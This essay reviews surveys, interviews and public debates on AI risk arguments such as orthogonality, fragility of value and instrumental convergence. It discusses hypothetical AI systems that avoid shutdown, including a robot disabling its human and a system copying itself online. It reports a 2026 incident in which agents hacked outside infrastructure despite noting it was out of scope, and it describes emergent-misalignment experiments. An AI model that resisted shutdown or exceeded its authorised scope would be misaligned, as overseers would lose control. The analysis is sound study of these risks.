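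Gates also skipped questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated. Nearly everyone still discussed the two main arguments, but only 55 people answered a later question about whether they would work on alignment. Among the 50 who responded to both that question and the first argument, 32% of those who had called the argument valid were already working on alignment or might be interested, compared with 31% of the others. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the sceptics who were asked were probably more open to such work than most. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence of a gap between believing the argument and acting on it.

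### Why people rejected the first argument

Gates's team lists five common reasons for rejecting the first argument: designers will write better objectives, testing will catch the failures, normal development will solve the problem, perfect alignment is unnecessary, and humans have alignment problems too.

Interviewees who expect better objectives deny the danger without denying orthogonality or fragility. If anything, they rely on orthogonality, since the choice of objective would hardly matter if intelligence alone determined a system's goals. An engineer could also accept fragility, believing that leaving out one human value would be disastrous, and still trust designers to include it.

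People who trust testing can also accept both claims. They assume that tests will reveal a system's bad goal and that people can then correct it. The shutdown argument challenges this assumption, because a system that expects people to shut it down for misbehaving has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Anyone who rejected the first argument because of testing therefore also needed a reply to the shutdown argument.

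The idea that normal development will solve the problem is harder to classify, because the team used this tag for many different answers. It is most naturally read as a forecast about engineering, and people who make that forecast again accept both claims but deny the danger. Gates found the answer puzzling, since developers could get steadily better at alignment without ever making a system match all human values. Some interviewees may have meant that more intelligent systems will understand people better. That would contradict orthogonality only if they also thought that understanding what people value must lead a system to care about it.

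The reason "Perfect alignment is not needed" comes closest to contradicting fragility. But Yudkowsky also accepts that some omissions would not be fatal, so an interviewee could give this reason and still agree that a future without any dislike of repetition would be a terrible loss. They might also have had in mind an AI with a narrow job, such as scheduling deliveries, which can be useful without understanding boredom or friendship. To find out whether they reject fragility, an interviewer would have to ask which values a powerful system could lack without disaster.

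People who pointed out that humans are misaligned too accepted that intelligent agents can have very different goals, but argued that the world copes with this. Their argument counts against fragility only if conflict among humans is a good model for conflict between humans and AI. Gates gave three reasons to doubt that it is: most individual people have much less power than a very advanced AI might have, people get to design AI systems, and humans resemble one another far more than they would resemble an AI.

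The last of these is the most relevant to fragility. Political enemies usually still get bored, love their children and prefer real friends to imaginary ones, so centuries of human conflict are weak evidence about a future shaped by a mind that lacks one of these values altogether. They are better evidence about power, because societies survive bad rulers partly by outlasting or overthrowing them.

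David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, gave almost the opposite analogy in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), one of the few interviews published under the interviewee's name. He compares humanity's position to that of primates that produced humans, who were "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and who now leave monkeys with no say in their own future.

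Duvenaud's analogy supports the view that a small mismatch is enough for people to lose control, which is a different claim from the future then being worthless. Asked how likely a great future was, Duvenaud replied that whatever takes over will be "having a great time", while people today will have "a really hard time preserving our values". Someone can therefore share most of AI safety researchers' worries and still think that a future without human values might contain something good.

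None of the five reasons clearly denies orthogonality. This fits AI Impacts' finding that only 5% of respondents called Russell's problem "not a real problem", but it is weak evidence that researchers accept the thesis. Gates asked about systems that miss their designers' intentions, which does not prompt people to consider whether intelligence leads to good goals. Gates also steered interviewees away from consciousness, which several wanted to discuss. Someone who thinks an agent needs consciousness to have its own goals, or that a conscious and intelligent being would come to care about others, might otherwise have objected to orthogonality.

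Objections to the shutdown argument were mostly practical as well. Interviewees said designers would avoid creating incentives to avoid shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Some thought people could physically stop a dangerous system, and others suggested not telling it that shutdown was possible. Gates replied that a system able to reason as well as a human might copy itself to the internet before anyone stopped it, and would probably work out that machines can be switched off.

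Other interviewees were judging priorities rather than the arguments. Seventeen said that misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine while Gates was conducting the interviews, and some people mentioned the war. Those who thought that highly general AI would never exist were also less likely to accept either argument. Some doubted that a machine could have human creativity, and others doubted that it could become intelligent without a body. They could reject an argument about the goals of highly intelligent systems because they didn't expect such systems to exist.

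### What happened after the interviews

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 reported a lasting effect and 12 said they had done something new. People who had accepted the first argument reported lasting effects less often (45%) than the rest (about 60%).

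These answers suggest that Gates was changing opinions while measuring them. They do not show that the interviews made people more worried, because Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved and there was no comparison group. In the post that accompanied the first transcripts, Gates compared the conversations to therapy and said that the relationship between the two people affects openness to discussion, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are. A less friendly interviewer, or one who did not argue back, might have counted fewer than 55 people as accepting the argument.

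In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) also looked for characteristics that predicted agreement. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Of the 55 people who accepted the first argument, 30 (55%) had never heard of AI alignment, compared with 59% of all interviewees. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). However, Gates examined many possible relationships without correcting for the fact that some will look strong by chance.

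### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a questionnaire to look for the beliefs behind disagreement about AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. To write the questionnaire, Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, then reworded the top nine as statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

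| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
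| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 37% who expect AI systems to be tools could still accept the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, whereas the statement is a forecast about whether future systems will have goals of their own. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no objectives of their own. This respondent argued that a system can be intelligent without having goals, which is compatible with the claim that an intelligent system with goals could have almost any goals.

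The statement about self-preservation is closer to instrumental convergence, but instrumental convergence does not require a separate survival drive to "spontaneously emerge". So someone who understood the argument well might disagree with Field's wording, while someone who simply assumes that any advanced mind will want to live might agree. None of the nine statements tests whether value is fragile.

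The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven or eight people. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents. But the percentages for the four career groups exactly match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so the number of safety researchers was probably eight. All nine of their average ratings are also multiples of one seventh, as they would be if only seven of them had rated the statements. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship at which Field conducted the study, so they are not a representative sample of safety researchers.

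### Two clusters of belief

Field concludes that experts fall into two camps. The first sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that AI systems will lack goals, that people can turn them off and that talk of catastrophe exaggerates the risk. The second sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects it to have drives for self-preservation and wants researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Beliefs also correlated with preferences about how fast to proceed. Respondents who thought people should never build artificial general intelligence rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.8 on average, while those who wanted it soon rated the statement 3.4.

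The pattern is plausible, but "camps" is too strong a word for it. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level the answers to one account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers to the other. Field also chose the five statements in the diagram of the clusters because they had the strongest correlations. The camps also overlapped. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

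### How many knew the concepts

Respondents also rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety concepts included scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
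| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract understates the share of researchers who had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Some of the remaining 63% had also heard of it but knew nothing more. The discussion section repeats the mistake and makes the same one about coherent extrapolated volition.

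Researchers are also often unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning itself. In the same sample, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard account of learning as reducing average error on training data.

People can also accept something like a claim without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most knew very little about instrumental convergence. A survey that asked researchers whether they accept "the orthogonality thesis" would probably miss some who accept the idea but don't know the term, so it would partly measure who had read Bostrom.

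Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were less sceptical. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 20 people were in the familiar group, so the gap would have closed if two or three of them had answered differently. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, though a correlation in a single survey cannot establish that.

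### The reading experiment

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, which Field assigned at random. One came from the same Stuart Russell essay that AI Impacts quotes. The others were an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

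They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four passages had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. The lack of a clear effect is relevant to the complaint that AI Impacts biased its respondents by showing them Russell's case without a reply, since a strong effect from reading Russell might have appeared here.

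However, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Opinions on whether catastrophic risks are overstated varied so much that the average ratings of two groups that size could differ by as much as 0.7 points on the five-point scale by chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but with so few readers it still cannot rule out a modest shift.

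Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. But half of Gates's interviewees reported that a conversation of about an hour had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The two results are compatible because an interviewer, unlike a five-minute passage, can answer a person's particular objection.

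## What machine learning researchers argue in public

Several well-known AI researchers have published their reasons for fearing advanced AI or dismissing that fear. In these essays and debates, they explain their reasoning in more depth than people do in survey answers or in interviews where they hear the argument for the first time. Few name the orthogonality thesis and almost none discuss the fragility of value, but most say enough about goals to show which versions of the claims they accept.

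Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell are both prominent sceptics of the danger from AI, but LeCun argues from a claim very like the orthogonality thesis, while Mitchell rejects the thesis.

### Sceptics who rely on orthogonality

In September 2019 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay in Scientific American. They argued that people expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence and social dominance went together in our evolution. AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, so in AI it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They considered the link between intelligence and dominance weak even among animals. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but live mostly alone,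 and the females do not seek dominance.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker had made the same point earlier. In a passage in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". LeCun later told the Financial Times that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even in humans (quoted in Belshaw, *AI, domination, and moral character*).

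All three rely on a version of orthogonality to reject the fear that intelligent machines will want to rule. If intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it, it doesn't bring a wish to rule. But it doesn't bring kindness either, so the premise that reassures LeCun worries Bostrom. The argument also doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, because a system could seek power as a means without wanting it for its own sake. When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds raised this objection. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money.

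### The 2019 exchange

Olds's comment started a long argument, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell gave a toy example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and the human switches the robot off with probability p. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If the button always works and carries no penalty, pressing it raises the expected reward to 1. So the robot should press the button whenever p is above zero, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

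Zador objected that attacking people is risky in real life because they retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability r, pressing the button yields 1 − r, which is better than leaving the human alone only if r is less than p. LeCun's main objection was that designers would add safeguards to the objective. If the robot loses k points for harming someone, pressing yields 1 − k, so pressing is never the better choice when the penalty is more than 1 point.

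Russell's calculation is correct, and so is LeCun's claim that a suitable penalty removes the incentive. The two men disagreed about whether designers would think of every penalty needed. Zador, trying to show that violence was unnecessary, suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The force field hurts nobody, so a penalty for harming people would not prevent it, and the robot's expected reward would return to 1. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

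LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but that it would matter only "in a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He also thought subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals. If the safeguards failed, he argued, people could add new terms to the objective, attack the machine physically, or use a second machine designed only to defeat the first. He expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing power.

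Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

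The Facebook example shows both that developers choose bad objectives and that they can replace them, so it can't settle whether people could still replace a bad objective once a system was much more capable. LeCun eventually listed what he thought the two men agreed on, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives and that objectives must therefore be updatable. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective people somehow could not modify.

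Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine learning researcher, took a position between LeCun and Zador's and Russell's. He agreed that people have much more control over machines than over one another, and had some hope that machines could learn values. But he found it hard to deny that future systems might find ways around attempts to give them harmless objectives. He argued that the more powerful an agent is, the more harm a mismatch between its objectives and human values would do, and the less time people would have to react. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. He also worried that someone greedy for power might deliberately release a dangerous system, but that concern is unrelated to orthogonality or fragility.

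In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complained that the participants never realised what they should be debating. He thought they should have asked how probable it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the AI's objective, that seeking power is the best strategy or that a system learns to seek it. The criticism is fair. Russell's robot example shows that a harmless-sounding goal can make harming people worthwhile, but not that this happens often. Zador claimed that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios, but he supported this with only a few examples. Bostrom's readers confuse the possible with the probable in the same way when they discuss orthogonality.

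Both sides of the exchange assumed that a machine's goals would depend on what people built into it or trained it to pursue, and nobody argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover good goals by itself. They said almost nothing about fragility, though LeCun conceded that designing good objectives is hard, and Russell said there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. Russell's alternative is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and avoids interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear. This would help whether value is fragile or merely hard to write down, so his support for it doesn't show that he accepts the fragility claim.

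### Intelligence that includes common sense

Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Portland State University, rejects the view of goals that both sides assumed. Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, answered that such a machine would lack the common sense, values and social judgement "without which general intelligence cannot exist". Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, by living in human society, but admitted having no proof that general intelligence works this way.

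Three years later, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell quoted Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis and objected to it. Mitchell wrote that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own and waits for humans to insert them. Human intelligence, Mitchell argued, is deeply connected with people's goals, values, sense of self and culture.

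This is a good objection to the idea that engineers could give a finished intelligence any goal they like, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't make that claim. It leaves open how an agent gets its goals, so a machine that acquired them through a bad upbringing would be as good an example as one programmed with them. People of similar intelligence, raised in the same culture, can also want very different things, which is awkward for Mitchell's argument. But all humans belong to one species, so the range of human goals may be a poor guide to the range of possible ones.

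Mitchell clearly rejects the idea that goals and intelligence are independent in any system people are likely to build. Mitchell also rejects strong orthogonality because, on this view, a mind without humanlike values would lack something it needs to think well. The view also differs from the convergence claim, since different upbringings should produce different goals.

LeCun and Mitchell therefore have incompatible reasons for doubting the danger. LeCun is confident partly because engineers will be able to modify a machine's objectives directly, which he thinks will make machines much easier to control than people. Mitchell expects that it won't be easy to insert or align a machine's objectives. If Mitchell is right about that but wrong that general intelligence requires good sense, machines would be harder to control than LeCun expects. Yet the two argued on the same side of a public debate,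 against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, about whether AI threatens humanity's existence (*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum discussion). Counting opinions by debate team would have treated their views as the same.

The table matches what these researchers wrote to the claims at issue as closely as possible, but none of them was answering a question worded this way.

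| | Could a very intelligent system have goals that are bad for people? | Would it seek survival or power as a means? | Can people give it good enough goals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell | Yes | Yes, if it optimises a fixed objective | Not by specifying them in advance |
| Bengio | Yes | Possibly | Perhaps, after more research |
| LeCun | Yes, if people design it badly | Only weakly, and safeguards can prevent it | Yes, and they can correct mistakes |
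| Zador | Yes, since it serves the goals people set | Rarely by attacking people | Not yet, but the problem is important |
| Mitchell | Unlikely, since it would need common sense and values | Common sense would restrain it | Not easily, since goals have to develop |

### How language models changed the argument

In a December 2022 article in Quanta, Mitchell described getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts as AI's most important open problem. Ethical ideas seemed especially hard. For example, people want an AI system to be truthful, but also to protect someone's privacy or avoid a needless insult. Within months, GPT-4 was handling many such cases sensibly. This weakened the prediction that machines would fail to learn what people value and started a dispute over whether believers in the complexity of value had made it.

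In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had claimed human values would be hard to specify, which is closely related to claiming that an AI would fail to understand them. Barnett distinguishes three achievements. An AI understands human values if it has the knowledge somewhere inside it. People can specify those values if they have a function they can consult that rates how good any outcome is. The AI cares about the values if they guide what it does. Understanding is not enough for specification, because an AI that understands human values might still lie about them or keep silent.

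Barnett argues that researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought both specifying values and getting an AI to care about them would be hard, and that specifying them has turned out to be easier than they expected. He does not accuse them of expecting AI to misunderstand people. His evidence includes Yudkowsky's story about a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a careless genie could grant by throwing her out of it. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about.

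GPT-4 usually does what people intend, and it can say which outcomes are good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to consult such a model as an adequate "human value function". He thinks the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values from data, because nobody could write them out by hand.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict human judgements. In his view, complexity matters because getting the right preferences into an AI is already unreliable, and it becomes more unreliable when those preferences are complicated.

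Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version of this reply in *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a mind that pursues tiny titanium cubes. It could calculate which action is the most moral and "could ace a written exam on ethics", but the results would not move it to act. They accept something close to strong orthogonality, but say that it does not settle which goals are easy to give an AI.

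Barnett has a good case about the history, since the broom and the burning building are both stories about wishes that leave something out. But the success of language models is not evidence against orthogonality. His own suggestion that people could connect a function representing human values to a general-purpose maximiser would work only if a capable system could pursue whatever objective it received.

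It doesn't refute fragility either, because a judge that matches ordinary people on ordinary cases may fail when a powerful system searches for the plan it rates highest. Suppose an AI considers a million plans, of which one is truly excellent. The judge gives that plan the top score, but mistakenly gives the same score to one in every thousand of the others. It scores about 99.9% of the plans correctly, yet about 1,000 plans share the top score and only one deserves it. An AI that picked among them at random would choose a bad plan about 999 times in 1,000. Soares made a similar point in reply to Barnett. He said the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when something optimises for them strongly, which answering ethical dilemmas does not test.

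The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, or what humanity would want if it were wiser. A model that imitates ordinary judgements well could still be a poor guide to what a wiser humanity would want. Barnett had anticipated this objection, arguing that it was unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement. He also argued that this demand was inconsistent with Yudkowsky's own essays, which described the problem as capturing the judgements a person would actually make.

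Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, writing that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but that it is simpler to suppose that alignment generalises well, as it might in a human. This is a claim about trained systems, and evidence about how models behave can count for or against it.

A 2026 incident is one piece of evidence against Barnett's further suggestion that a model that understands human wishes probably cares about them as well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that people did not intend the attack and carried on anyway. One wrote that exploiting outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded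 that they should continue. Barnett could fairly say that the agent identified the limits correctly, which is all that his original argument requires, but identifying them did not stop it. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

### How much of human value an AI needs

Other writers dispute the step from fragile values to dangerous AI. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the formation of human values "is not that complex" and relies on principles similar to those behind current machine learning. This could be true even if human values are themselves complex, because a simple learning process can produce complicated values from a lifetime of experience. Pope's claim gives a reason to expect that a similar process could give AI systems similar values, provided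 that their training resembles human experience in the ways that matter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a safe AI doesn't need to share people's long-term aims. In his view, it mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, and its reasons for doing so need not be especially human. If he is right, the fragility of value could be true but matter much less. An AI that didn't mind repetition would be a harmless assistant if it reliably left important decisions to people, even though it would be disastrous to let it decide the future alone.

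Großmann questions whether there is a fixed set of values that AI could fail to match. People disagree with one another, their views change over decades, and widespread use of AI may itself change what they want. If so, AI systems will help shape the standard people judge them by. One proposed answer is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, but Großmann thinks this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

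This is a serious problem for the strongest form of the fragility claim, which requires a detailed inheritance of human morals but doesn't specify whose. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's examples, because people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree that a future with no conscious beings had lost something essential.

### Emergent misalignment

Optimists and pessimists both cite one experimental result as evidence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it extra training on a narrow task. They used 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

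It also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

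Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Models trained on secure code did not develop the same broad misbehaviour. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class.

Optimists can take this as a sign that good behaviours are linked inside a model. If teaching one bad habit leads to many others, teaching some good habits may lead to the rest, and developers wouldn't have to instil each part of human values separately. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, calling the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one" in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of their supplement. But they doubt that whatever the model represents as goodness would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it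 could. As an example of how the representation can go wrong, they cite Llama 2, an older model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

Pessimists also doubt that a model acts on a concept of goodness just because it has one. A little tuning makes a model profess virtue or vice, depending on the direction of the tuning. They can therefore cite the same experiment as evidence that a model's good conduct is shallow.

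Later studies have complicated both readings. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used open models' internal representations from before any harmful training to measure how far 822 prompts were from the training data. After training, prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers, and the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07.

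The true relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and they reported the best result from any layer of each model. A language model assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated at about 0.6 with those of human annotators. In three of the four datasets, prompts that left the model more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

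Their other tests are stronger evidence against the optimistic reading. If a single internal direction separated good conduct from bad, training models on different harmful data should move them in roughly the same direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The team tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice by removing the insecure-code direction, but this made it misbehave more. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

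These results also count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona, since models prompted to adopt an evil persona did not show the same dependence on distance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect brittle. Differences in answer length explained most of the rapid recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce, but after the researchers equalised the lengths, further training could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

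Emergent misalignment is mainly evidence about trained systems. It counts against the view that a model's conduct is unrelated to its capabilities, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in stronger models and hardly at all in weaker ones. It also shows that a small amount of training can make a fairly capable model behave very badly, which fits the weak form of orthogonality. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends a hitman in another may not be pursuing anything. The experiment also did not test how much worse a future would be if it lacked one human value.

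Neither side predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study that produced the effect in much smaller models, mentions a survey in which experts had found it highly unexpected. Both sides interpreted the result afterwards to fit their existing views, so it supports either view less than a successful prediction would have.

### Open letters and familiar names

People sometimes use signatures on open letters to count who accepts the case for AI risk. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

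Neither text mentions the goals of intelligent agents. Someone could sign the 2023 statement because they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic, and the 2026 letter because they think governments need more time to adapt. Someone who shares Mitchell's view of intelligence could sign either one. A signature also doesn't show which belief changed when someone became more worried. In 2019 Bengio already accepted that a capable system might have harmful goals, but saw reasons to think such systems were not coming soon. He could have signed in 2023 after changing his mind only about the timing.

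Official reports have the same limitation. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which lists Hinton and Russell among its senior advisers. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, is another adviser. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual adviser, so its chapter on loss of control cannot be taken as Hinton's opinion.

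Public arguments show which positions exist and which objections a good survey should distinguish, but not how many researchers hold each view. The same few people appear repeatedly, and a few famous researchers can make a field look evenly split when it isn't. Researchers who have no firm view or find the question dull seldom write essays about it, and editors have little reason to ask them to.

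## What philosophers argue about intelligence and moral motivation

Some philosophers take seriously the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out good goals for itself, a possibility nobody raised in the 2019 exchange between LeCun, Russell and others. Whether a philosopher believes it depends largely on their meta-ethics, meaning their views about what moral claims are, whether any are true and how they move people to act.

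A moral realist thinks that torturing a cat for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Moral cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think that someone who says "torture is wrong" is expressing disapproval, much like booing, rather than describing anything. Realists are cognitivists, but some cognitivists, such as error theorists, reject realism. Error theorists think that all moral judgements are false, much as an atheist thinks that all beliefs about what God commands are false.

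Suppose a man says he ought to visit his sick mother but feels no motivation to go. According to motivational internalism, he can't have sincerely judged that he ought to, because a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. Externalists think he may have made that judgement sincerely and still feel no motivation.

The Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, is that reason alone sets no final goals. A traveller can work out that the last train leaves at six, but this makes her hurry only if she already wants to get home. If Hume was right, it is hard to be both a cognitivist and an internalist, because a moral belief would motivate an agent only if the agent also happened to want to be good. The main argument that intelligence leads to morality needs both positions, so its supporters normally have to reject the Humean view.

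### From moral truth to moral action

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has helped to spell that argument out while doubting that it works. Moral realism was one of four challenges to Bostrom's account of AI goals in Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the necessary assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Step by step, the argument runs:

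1. Some moral claims are true for every agent, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. It would sincerely judge that it ought to act on them.
4. That judgement would move it strongly enough to override its other goals.

A sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore act morally, even if its makers wanted something else. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts a version of this conclusion, holding that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values regardless of its designers' wishes.

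Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths for an AI to discover. Error theorists think there are no moral truths at all. Häggström quotes Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong, but thinks that adding "it is true that" contributes nothing. On a view like Blackburn's, an AI that doesn't care about babies has terrible attitudes but hasn't missed a fact that more intelligence would help it discover. Relativists accept moral truths but tie them to a culture or point of view, so the truths for a machine might differ from those for people.

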